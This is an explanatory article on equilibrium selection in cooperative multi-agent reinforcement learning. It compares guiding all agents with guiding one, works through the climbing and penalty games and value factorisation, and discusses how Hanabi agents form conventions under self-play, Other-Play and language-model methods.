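# Steering cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: guiding every agent or only one

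## Teams of learning agents and the choice between equilibria

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn this way in a shared environment. The problem is cooperative when the agents share the reward. For example, a group of warehouse robots might all receive one point each time an order leaves the building.

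A cooperative team can often do its job in several ways. For example, cars can all keep left or all keep right, and either rule works if everyone follows it. Such a shared rule is called a convention. Agents that learn from the task reward alone may settle on a poor convention or one that nobody wanted.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the obvious remedy, guiding every agent, is often impractical. At a complex intersection, for example, nobody can give every vehicle its own instructions at the same moment, partly because the vehicles have no universal communication protocol. The paper proposes guiding one vehicle, perhaps by telling it to yield at a critical moment, and letting the others adjust to it. The open question is when guiding one agent can replace guiding all of them.

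### The team-reward Markov game

Liu and colleagues model a cooperative team as a team-reward Markov game, which has six parts:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of joint actions, each of which lists one action for every agent;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the next state from the current state and the joint action;
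- a reward function *R*, which gives one number for the whole team;
- an episode length *L*, after which play stops.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and a joint policy π contains one policy for each agent. At timestep *t* the environment is in state sₜ, the agents take the joint action aₜ, and the team receives R(sₜ, aₜ). The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward:

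max over π of E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with *t* running from 0 to *L*.

The total inside the brackets is the task return. Liu and colleagues write *T* as a function that gives one next state for each joint action. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) uses the more general form, in which *T* gives the probability of each possible next state.

Agents rarely see the whole state. Amato's model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), therefore adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a function that gives their probabilities. Two different states can look the same to an agent, so its policy usually depends on the whole history of its own actions and observations. A policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse.

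Partial observation also makes coordination harder, because no agent knows what its teammates have seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two rescuers choosing between two doors, one of which has a victim behind it. Each rescuer gets a private signal that indicates the correct door 80 percent of the time, and the team is penalized if the rescuers split up. With a penalty of 2, the best joint policy is for both to follow their signals, which gives an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals gives an expected score of −0.4, so the rescuers do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. A planner who saw both signals would expect 6.0 with either penalty. In the high-penalty case, "always left" and "always right" are equally good, and the rescuers only need to agree on one of them.

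### Why a team can have several equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In a team with one shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán proves this by noting that if an agent could gain by deviating from the best joint policy, the shared reward would rise, so that policy would not be the best.

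A team can reach a Nash equilibrium that is far from its optimum. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team receives *K* if both choose 1, nothing if both choose 0, and loses *P* if they differ, with *K* and *P* both positive. If both choose 0, neither agent has reason to switch alone, because that would reduce the reward from 0 to −*P*. The team therefore stays at 0 and forgoes *K*, which can be arbitrarily large. Liu and colleagues describe maximising the team's objective as equivalent to reaching a Nash equilibrium, but the implication holds only from optimum to equilibrium.

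Garrido-Merchán reads this game as a conflict between payoff dominance (which equilibrium has the higher payoff) and risk dominance (which action has the higher expected payoff for an agent unsure of its partner). That reading seems wrong for the two-action case. An agent that gives its partner even odds expects (*K* − *P*)/2 from choosing 1 and −*P*/2 from choosing 0, so the equilibrium with the higher payoff is also risk-dominant. The two can conflict only if there are more actions or the payoffs differ between the players. The penalty still matters because it widens the range of beliefs about the partner for which 0 is the better choice. With *K* = 10 and *P* = 100, choosing 1 is better only if the partner chooses 1 more than about 48 percent of the time.

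Equilibria can also be equally good. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may end with both agents always sending 0, and another with both always sending 1. Each run achieves a perfect score, but an agent from the first run paired with an agent from the second scores nothing.

Equilibrium selection concerns which Nash equilibrium the agents end up in. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a game between two logistics companies, A and B, that share a warehouse. Each company programs its robots either to optimise the use of space (Space) or to move items quickly (Speed). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

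| | B chooses Space | B chooses Speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A chooses Speed** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria because a company that switches alone lowers its own payoff, from 9 to 6 at (Space, Space) and from 5 to 3 at (Speed, Speed). Both companies prefer (Space, Space), but they can move there from (Speed, Speed) without a loss only if they switch together.

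B's best choice depends on what it expects A to do. If A chooses Space with probability *p*, B expects 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p* from Space and 6*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + *p* from Speed. The difference is 5*p* − 2, so B prefers Space when *p* exceeds 0.4. The same threshold applies to A. If both companies choose Space with probability exactly 0.4, neither has a reason to change. This is a third equilibrium, worth 5.4 to each, but a small shift in either company's behaviour upsets it.

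The threshold separates starting points that lead to different equilibria. If both companies begin by choosing Space 30 percent of the time, each finds Speed better by 0.5 and moves towards it, which makes Speed even more attractive to the other. If both begin by choosing Space 50 percent of the time, Space is better by 0.5 and both move towards it instead. The set of starting points from which learning leads to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out that guaranteeing convergence once learners are near a stable equilibrium does not determine which equilibrium they reach. The warehouse is an easy case because ordinary learners that start at even odds should reach (9, 9) without help.

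The warehouse payoffs are symmetric but not a single shared reward, because the companies receive different amounts when their choices differ. If both companies instead received the sum of the two payoffs, the outcomes would be worth 18, 9, 9 and 10. Both equilibria would remain, but the gain from Space would become 10*p* − 1 and the threshold would fall to 0.1, shrinking the bad equilibrium's basin.

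### How the agents learn

The simplest method is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Examples are independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent adjusts its policy directly. Garrido-Merchán points out that this assumption about the other agents is exactly right when their policies are frozen but false when they are learning too.

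Learning in a team is difficult because each learner's environment changes as the others learn, a problem called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment's rules stay fixed. In the warehouse example, when A chooses Space 80 percent of the time, B's expected return is 7.8 from Space and 5.8 from Speed. If A's share of Space falls to 20 percent, those returns become 4.2 and 5.2, so B's best choice switches to Speed although the payoff table is the same. What B learned earlier is now misleading. Some algorithms respond by giving old data less weight or by marking each record with its age.

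Another response is to let one agent learn at a time while the others keep their policies fixed. This makes the learner's environment stationary, although *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it slows learning. Amato adds that if the agents take turns until none can improve, the result is a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. If A is fixed at *p* = 0.3 while B learns, B will learn Speed, and when A learns next, it will choose Speed too. Stability and equilibrium selection are separate problems, and the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists them as such.

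The most common approach today is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Agents may share any information during training, such as the true state or one another's policies, but afterwards each acts on its own observations. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and he uses it for any method that trains with information the agents will lack later. Most CTDE methods belong to one of two families. In value factorisation, which includes VDN and QMIX, each agent has its own estimate of how good its actions are. The algorithm combines these into one estimate for the team and trains the combined estimate on the team's reward. Each agent then chooses actions using its own estimate. In centralised-critic methods such as MAPPO, a critic uses everyone's information to estimate the value of the team's situation, and the algorithm uses that estimate to improve each agent's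 policy.

CTDE eases non-stationarity because the learning algorithm can take the other agents' changes into account. It can also help a team leave a poor equilibrium, since it can evaluate joint changes that no agent would make alone. But when two conventions earn the same reward, as in the game of matching symbols, more information in training gives no reason to prefer either, so the preference has to come from something else.

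Many cooperative systems also use parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one neural network and each agent's experience trains it. This speeds up learning, and the agents can still behave differently because they have different histories and because designers often add an agent's index number to its input. However, parameter sharing makes it harder to guide only one agent, since training meant for that agent changes the network they all use. Liu and colleagues therefore give each agent its own parameters.

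### Three arrangements for guidance

How agents learn and what outside signal they receive are separate design choices. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, complain that MARL papers tend to present complete algorithms, which makes it hard to tell which part a contribution changes. They treat the learning algorithm, the reward model and the mode of training as separate modules, which an experimenter can vary one at a time. Liu and colleagues similarly separate "learning paradigms", such as independent learning and CTDE, from "interaction paradigms", which concern guidance. If one team has both a guided agent and CTDE while another has neither, comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the guidance.

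Guidance usually serves a secondary goal, which is something the guide wants beyond success at the task, such as the use of a particular convention. The secondary return is the total reward for meeting that goal. Liu and colleagues compare three arrangements, drawn as influence diagrams (graphs of what each agent knows, decides and wants). When there is a secondary goal, the arrangements differ as follows.

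| Arrangement | Who receives the outside signal | What the agents maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organisation | No agent | Task return |
| Global guidance | Every agent | Task return plus secondary return |
| Targeted intervention | One chosen agent | The targeted agent: task return plus secondary return. The others: task return |

Designers can also use global guidance solely to help the team learn its task, for example by giving every agent extra rewards. Liu and colleagues' method for targeted intervention, pre-strategy intervention (PSI), adds a learned guiding input to one agent's decision.

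A simple bonus shows the difference in the warehouse. Suppose both companies have settled on Speed. Under self-organisation, they stay there. Under global guidance, an outside party pays each company a bonus for choosing Space, and any bonus above 2 makes Space the better choice whatever the other company does. Under targeted intervention, only A receives the bonus. A switches to Space, and once B has seen A choose Space more than 40 percent of the time, B gains by switching too. The outside party can then stop paying, because at (9, 9) neither company gains by switching back alone.

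The argument assumes that B is still learning, that it can observe or experience the effect of A's actions, and that its own payoff rewards it for following A. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption when they suppose that B plays its best response to A. A bonus of its own would lead B to choose Space even if it ignored A.

The warehouse is also an easier case than the one their theory addresses. In the theory, the guide picks among equilibria that all achieve the maximum task return, and the secondary goal must not conflict with the task. In the warehouse, the preferred equilibrium has a higher return, so B has a strong reason of its own to follow A. When two conventions have the same return, B's only reason to adopt A's is that a mismatch lowers the team's return.

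## Agents without guidance in small matrix games

In a matrix game, the agents choose their actions at the same time and a table gives the payoff. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, describe two such games in which agents that share every reward can still miss their best equilibrium. Researchers still use both as tests, partly because the agents' best actions are easy to work out by hand.

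### The climbing game and the penalty game

In the climbing game, two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell.

| | Column agent: a | Column agent: b | Column agent: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the row agent's action written first, (a, a) and (b, b) are both equilibria. If only one agent switches from b to a at (b, b), the team's payoff falls from 7 to −30. The outcome (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because the row agent can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

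Early in training, each agent learns alongside a teammate that is still trying things out. If the teammate picks each action a third of the time, the average payoffs are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Column agent | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents therefore learn to prefer c, although the best outcome requires both to choose a. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which an action that is tolerable with any partner looks better than one that is excellent with the right partner. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) describes the same problem by saying that (c, c) "shadows" the two equilibria. If one agent deviates from (c, c), the payoff never falls below 0, whereas a deviation from either equilibrium can lower it to −30.

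The trap can persist after the random phase. Suppose the column agent no longer chooses c, and chooses a with probability *p* and b otherwise. The row agent then expects 41*p* − 30 from a and 0 from c, so a is worth choosing only if *p* exceeds about 73 percent. In the warehouse game, the threshold was 40 percent.

The penalty game has two best outcomes, and its penalty *k* is zero or negative.

| | Column agent: a | Column agent: b | Column agent: c |
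|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: a** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **Row agent: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row agent: c** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

If its teammate acts at random, an agent averages (10 + *k*)/3 from a or c and 2/3 from b, so b looks best whenever *k* is below −8. Even if both agents avoid b, they still have to agree on a or c.

### What independent and joint-action learners converged to

In a matrix game, an agent that uses independent Q-learning (IQL) repeats three steps, where Q(x) is its estimate of the value of its action x:

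1. It chooses an action, usually one with a high estimate but sometimes another, in order to explore.
2. It receives the team reward *r*.
3. It moves the estimate for that action towards the reward: Q(x) ← Q(x) + α(*r* − Q(x)), where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1.

In a game with several states, *r* in the last step becomes *r* plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With α = 0.1 and an initial estimate of 0, one failed attempt at (a, a) lowers Q(a) to −3, and it then takes three successful attempts to make the estimate positive. With a teammate that acts randomly, failures with a reward of −30 are as common as successes.

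Claus and Boutilier's agents explored by choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(x)/τ). The "temperature" τ starts high, which makes the choices almost random, and falls over time. In the climbing game, τ started at 10,000 and the agents played about 2,500 rounds. They first settled on (c, c). The row agent then discovered that b gave a reward of 6, and after a delay the column agent also switched to b. The team stayed at (b, b), because each earlier improvement had needed only one agent to change its action, while moving from (b, b) to (a, a) requires both to change.

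Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe the teammate's actions and keep a separate estimate for each of the nine joint actions. These learners can learn that (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but they value each of their own actions by weighting the estimates by how often the teammate has chosen each action so far. The result is close to the average that IQL learns directly. In a simple game that gives a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners over 50 rounds, averaged over 100 trials. The independent learners reached each of the two equilibria in about half of their trials.

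In the penalty game, the chance of reaching a best equilibrium fell as the penalty grew, and Claus and Boutilier considered convergence to (b, b) virtually certain at *k* = −100. That conclusion depends heavily on how the agents explore. With the same penalty, Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners for 3,000 rounds from a starting temperature of 5,000. None of 1,000 trials ended at a best equilibrium when the temperature fell by 10 percent per round, but 96.6 percent did when it fell by 0.3 percent. At 0.2 percent, the figure dropped to 73.4 percent, probably because the temperature was still about 12 at the end and the agents had not finished exploring. In the climbing game, only 16 percent of trials reached (a, a), even with a tuned schedule.

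Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach some equilibrium if the learning rate shrinks suitably, the agents keep sampling every action, and their exploration rate gradually falls towards zero. This equilibrium need not be the best one, and they warn that convergence may be too slow to be useful in complicated games.

### What VDN and QMIX can represent

Value factorisation trains the agents together, so it might be expected to avoid the trap. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), comes from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. VDN gets the team value Q_tot by adding the values Qᵢ that the agents' networks give to the chosen actions:

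Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

The algorithm adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error between Q_tot and a target, which is the team reward plus the discounted team value of the best next joint action. Because the team value is a sum, the agents maximise it when each picks the action with its own highest value. In two-player maze tasks, this method worked better than independent learning or one central learner.

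No sum of the agents' individual values can reproduce the climbing game's payoffs. In any such sum, the values of (a, a) and (b, b) add up to the same total as those of (a, b) and (b, a), because both totals contain the same four individual values. In the game, the first total is 18 and the second is −60.

QMIX relaxes the constraint. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum with a mixing network whose weights are never negative. Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team value:

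∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*.

A second set of networks computes the mixing weights from the full state, which is available only during training. Training otherwise works as in VDN, and each agent can again choose the action with the highest value by its own estimates.

Monotonic mixing can represent some games that a sum cannot. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one agent first chooses between a safe state, where every joint action has a payoff of 7, and a risky state, where the payoffs are 0, 1, 1 and 8. If all four risky joint actions are equally common in the data, the closest sum gives the best one a value of 6.5, so the agent wrongly prefers the safe state. A monotonic function can fit the risky payoffs exactly, because each agent's second action is better whatever the other does.

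The climbing game lacks that property. For the row agent, a is better than b when the column agent chooses a, but worse when the column agent chooses b. QMIX must rank the row agent's actions in the same order in both cases. The table below gives the closest fits, by squared error, when all nine joint actions are equally common in training.

| Joint action (row, column) | True payoff | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotonic function (QMIX) |
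|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 11 | −9.2 | 4.3 |
| a, b | −30 | −10.6 | −17.7 |
| a, c | 0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| b, a | −30 | −8.6 | −17.7 |
| b, b | 7 | −9.9 | −17.7 |
| b, c | 6 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| c, a | 0 | −1.2 | 4.3 |
| c, b | 0 | −2.6 | 0 |
| c, c | 5 | 8.8 | 5 |

Both fits give (c, c) the highest value. VDN's individual values are the averages that an independent learner would find, shifted by a constant, so VDN chooses (c, c) for the same reason an independent learner does.

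As the agents explore less, their data come from fewer cells and the fits change. When the team mostly plays (c, c) and only one agent deviates at a time, a sum can fit every cell the team visits, including the 6 at (b, c), so VDN could climb to (b, b) as the independent learners did. But a sum that fits the cells around (b, b) predicts −30 − 30 − 7 = −67 for (a, a), where the actual payoff is 11.

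These limits matter only in tasks with this kind of structure. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX clearly outperformed IQL and VDN in battles in the video game StarCraft II. They also cite work by Mahajan and others showing that QMIX's constraint can prevent it from learning the best policy, and that more random exploration makes the problem worse.

An engineering example suggests where the problem arises in practice. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to inspect and repair a system with four components and compared them with a near-optimal central planner. When the system needed all four components to work, each agent had reason to look after its component almost regardless of the others, and the agents' costs were on average only 0.3 percent from the optimum.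 When any one working component was enough, whether a repair was worth paying for depended on what the other agents did, and the average gap was 10.3 percent. The agents still consistently beat optimised rules of thumb.

### Learning to favour the better equilibrium

One remedy is to make the agents optimistic about their teammates. In distributed Q-learning, an agent raises its estimate after a good result but never lowers it after a bad one, because it assumes the bad result was the teammate's mistake. Hysteretic Q-learning does lower estimates, but slowly. Recursive FMQ combines an action's average payoff with its highest payoff, and gives the highest more weight when it occurs often. Matignon and colleagues compared these methods over 500 trials per game and recorded how often the agents ended up choosing a best joint action.

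| Method | Penalty game, *k* = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, partly random payoffs | Climbing game, fully random payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Optimism solves the original games but fails when payoffs are noisy, because an agent that cannot see its teammate's actions may mistake a lucky payoff for good coordination. Recursive FMQ handles noisy payoffs best, but it works only in matrix games.

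Pareto Actor-Critic applies optimism to games with many states and uses centralised training. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that in a cooperative game the outcome that is best for one agent is best for all. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies.
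2. A central critic learns to estimate the value of joint actions.
3. For each action an agent might take, the algorithm finds the teammates' responses that give the highest estimated value.
4. It updates the agent's policy as if the teammates would respond that way.

In the climbing game, the row agent now compares 11, 7 and 5 instead of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so it learns a.

The researchers compared Pareto Actor-Critic with seven other methods, using five training runs each. It was the only one to reach a best equilibrium in all three matrix games, which were the penalty game and the climbing games with two and three agents. MAPPO succeeded only in the penalty game. Friends Q-learning, which makes the same optimistic assumption as Pareto Actor-Critic, succeeded in both climbing games but failed in the penalty game, where one agent sometimes aimed for (a, a) while the other aimed for (c,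 c). In a foraging task with three agents and a penalty for failed attempts, Pareto Actor-Critic scored close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO scored about 0.6.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required, since the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions. Christianos and colleagues also built a version that needs less computation because it estimates team value from individual agents and pairs. However, it converged to a worse equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game, where the best payoff depends on all three agents at once.

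*QSIM* (2026) still uses a version of the climbing game as a hard test, and reports that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes factorising the team value in several rounds, each required to find a strictly better joint action than the last. It reports better results than earlier factorisation methods in matrix games, predator-prey tasks and StarCraft II. Small games with fixed payoffs are largely solved, but methods that consider every joint action do not scale, and methods that need less computation can miss the best equilibrium.

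### What the payoffs leave open

All these methods are designed to find higher payoffs, so they do not help an outside party that wants (a, a) rather than (c, c) in the penalty game, where both have the same payoff. Garrido-Merchán notes that, apart from this choice among equally good joint actions, a cooperative game with full information reduces to a single-agent planning problem.

When the better equilibrium does give a higher reward, one agent could in principle lead the team to it. Claus and Boutilier suggest that an agent might deliberately repeat an action that lowers its immediate reward until its teammate adapts. In the climbing game, each round at −30 gives the team 37 less than staying at (b, b), while each later round at (a, a) gives only 4 more, so the team needs more than nine rounds at (a, a) to make up for each failed one. An outside party could instead give the row agent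 a bonus for choosing a, but the bonus would have to exceed 37 while the column agent still plays b, compared with 2 in the warehouse. If the row agent divides its choices between a and b, the column agent's best choice is a once the row agent chooses a more than about 77 percent of the time.

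## Conventions that arise without guidance in Hanabi

In the penalty game, two agents only have to agree on one of two actions. A convention in the card game Hanabi is more like a code, which gives meanings to many signals and works only between players who know it. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for cooperative agents and released software for training them on it. Many researchers have since used Hanabi to study which conventions agents reach on their own.

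### The rules and an example hand

Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and each stack runs from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's hint tokens, and the team starts with eight.
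- **Discard a card.** This recovers one token, but the card is out of the game.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. A team that loses all three lives scores 0 under the published rules, although many researchers give it the points it had earned by then.

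Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the initial 8, up to 17 recovered by discarding, and 4 earned by completing stacks. That many hints cannot reveal the colour and number of all 25 cards the team needs to play, so good players make each hint convey more than its literal meaning.

In one of their examples, the red stack is empty and the yellow stack has already passed 1. Player 1 holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which is useless. Hinting "1" would mark both cards, while hinting "red" marks only the red 1 but does not reveal its number. From the hint's literal content alone, playing the card would be a gamble, because only three of the ten red cards are 1s. The hint works because both players take "red" to mean "play this card". Player 1 can reason that nobody would spend a scarce hint token on a red card that was not playable, and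 so plays it.

The finesse, a more advanced move, gets two cards played with one token. The teammate instead hints "2" to Player 2, who holds a red 2 and will probably mistake it for the white 2 that the team needs next. Player 1 acts first, sees the red 2, and realises that the hint makes sense only if Player 1 holds the red 1. Player 1 then plays the card most likely to be the red 1, such as the most recently drawn one, which makes the red 2 playable. If Player 1 does not reason this way, Player 2 plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

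### What separately trained teams learn

A Hanabi team can get stuck without a signaling convention. If nobody acts on hints, a player gains nothing by starting to give meaningful ones, and if nobody gives meaningful hints, players have no reason to pay attention to them. This is an equilibrium, though a poor one. An agent that an outside party had taught to signal would likewise gain nothing by signaling until its partner learned to respond.

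Bard and colleagues trained agents through self-play, in which one learning process controls all the players. Their actor-critic agent, ACHA, averaged 22.73 points in two-player games after more than 20 billion training steps. They then paired ten ACHA agents from separate training runs with one another. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in the new pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any unfamiliar partner. One agent used colour hints to indicate that its teammate could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

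Rainbow, a value-based agent that remembered only the last action, reached nearly the same strategy in every training run. It mostly gave number hints, which typically meant that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the short memory left few possible strategies and that early failures gave all the runs similar starting estimates. The learning algorithm can therefore influence which convention emerges, even when the game and the reward are the same.

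Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the divergence more systematically. They took the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi, and trained 12 agents with each of four variants, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. They compared self-play scores with cross-play scores, which come from pairing agents trained by the same method in separate runs. One variant added the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable or safe to discard.

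| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by only 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one pair of SAD agents, each agent's code worked well within its own team, but the first used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second understood it as "play your second card".

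Cross-play uses agents that have finished training, and the low scores show that such agents cannot follow an unfamiliar convention. Targeted intervention requires a partner that is still learning, which might adapt to the convention.

### Removing arbitrary codes with Other-Play

Other-Play is Hu and colleagues' method for preventing conventions that a stranger could not guess. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together learn to choose one of the nine, but two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out. A team that chooses it scores 0.1 less in self-play, but each agent gets 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way.

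The method relies on symmetries, which are ways to relabel a game without changing its rules or payoffs. In Hanabi, swapping the colours is a symmetry, and there are 120 ways to arrange five colours. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return *J*:

max over π of J(π₁, π₂).

Other-Play instead averages over random relabellings φ of the partner's policy:

max over π of E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ].

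In training, this takes three steps:

1. At the start of each game, the algorithm draws a random rearrangement of the colours separately for each agent.
2. Each agent observes and acts in its own recoloured version of the game. A hint that one agent gives as "blue" may reach the other as "green", and the cards change colour to match.
3. The algorithm updates the policies from the resulting score, as in ordinary self-play.

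A code such as "blue means discard your first card" now fails most of the time, because the partner sees the intended colour in only one game out of five. A hint's literal meaning is still correct, because the card and the hint change colour together.

Other-Play cannot remove every arbitrary convention. The rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" works under all 120 rearrangements of the colours, and one of Hu and colleagues' agents learned a rule of this kind. That agent was the worst partner for the best agent trained with SAD and Other-Play. "Any colour hint means play your first card" would work just as well under every rearrangement, so two training runs could still learn different rules.

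Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best rule independent designers could adopt if they had no shared names for actions and observations. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that Other-Play is not the best rule, because it does not consistently choose between incompatible policies that maximise its objective. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the extended method is optimal for this problem. But they concluded that the problem was badly posed, since researchers had wanted to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

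Hu and colleagues also tested agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Pairs with the Other-Play agent scored 15.75 on average and lost all three lives in 45 percent of games, while pairs with the self-play agent scored 9.15 and lost all three lives in 85 percent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of 20 shuffled decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. The average scores include cards played before the third life was lost, so they would be lower under the published rules.

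The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it was a poor partner for people. High cross-play scores within one method can mean that the method, like Rainbow, keeps producing the same conventions, which are unfamiliar to people.

### Text-based agents and language models

More recent work suggests that how an agent represents the game also affects its conventions. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, describe R3D2, which learns through ordinary self-play but reads the game as text. Earlier agents received the state as a string of bits and chose from a fixed list of actions. R3D2 uses a small language model to turn descriptions of the state and each possible action into vectors, then estimates each action's value from its vector and the state's. Swapping red and blue changes only a few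 words in the descriptions, so the agent can apply what it learns about one colour to another without being told that the colours are interchangeable.

In two-player games, R3D2 scored about as high in cross-play as in self-play, which Sudhakar and colleagues report as a first for Hanabi agents trained through self-play. With three to five players, agents trained with independent Q-learning or Other-Play scored well with their training partners and badly with other partners, while R3D2 agents trained for one player count scored above 15 with both. A version that read text but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play, so the text alone does not explain the result. R3D2 also cooperated with agents trained by other algorithms. These comparisons used three training runs per method and included no human partners.

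Language models scored low in early tests, although they learn from human writing and so might be expected to do well with people. Sudhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 and o3-mini a text description of the game and a list of legal moves. GPT-4 lost all three lives in every game. With the prompt "You are an expert Hanabi player", o3-mini averaged 7.66 points, and a longer prompt with advice on strategy raised this to 12.0. The averages come from only three random seeds, and both models are now old. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models in games with two to five players. It reports that training a small open model on Hanabi data closed the gap in score with strong proprietary reasoning models.

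With language models, researchers can also supply a convention in words. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses a prompt that contains the rules, the current game state and a set of conventions written by human players. A model that follows these conventions has received guidance beyond the task reward, so its behaviour is not evidence of what agents discover on their own.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a much smaller game to isolate the choice of convention. In its modified version of Tiny Hanabi, two equally good conventions each earn 10 points, and the first player can instead choose a safe action that earns 8 if the second player responds sensibly. If the players have even odds of choosing the same convention, the safe action has the higher expected score when a mismatch earns less than 6. As with the levers, a team that could agree on a convention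 in advance would have no reason to choose the safe action.

### The chop and the 5 Save

The conventions in that prompt come from the H-Group, a community of online players that started in February 2016. According to its *About* page, members agree on their conventions at the start of a game. They therefore share the meanings before anyone gives a hint.

One convention determines which card a player discards. The H-Group's *Beginner's Guide* defines the chop as the oldest card in a player's hand that no hint has marked. New cards enter at the left, in slot 1, so in an unmarked hand of five cards the chop is slot 5. If a hint marks slot 5, the chop moves to slot 4. A player with nothing better to do discards the chop, so teammates can see which card is in danger and wait to give hints about the others.

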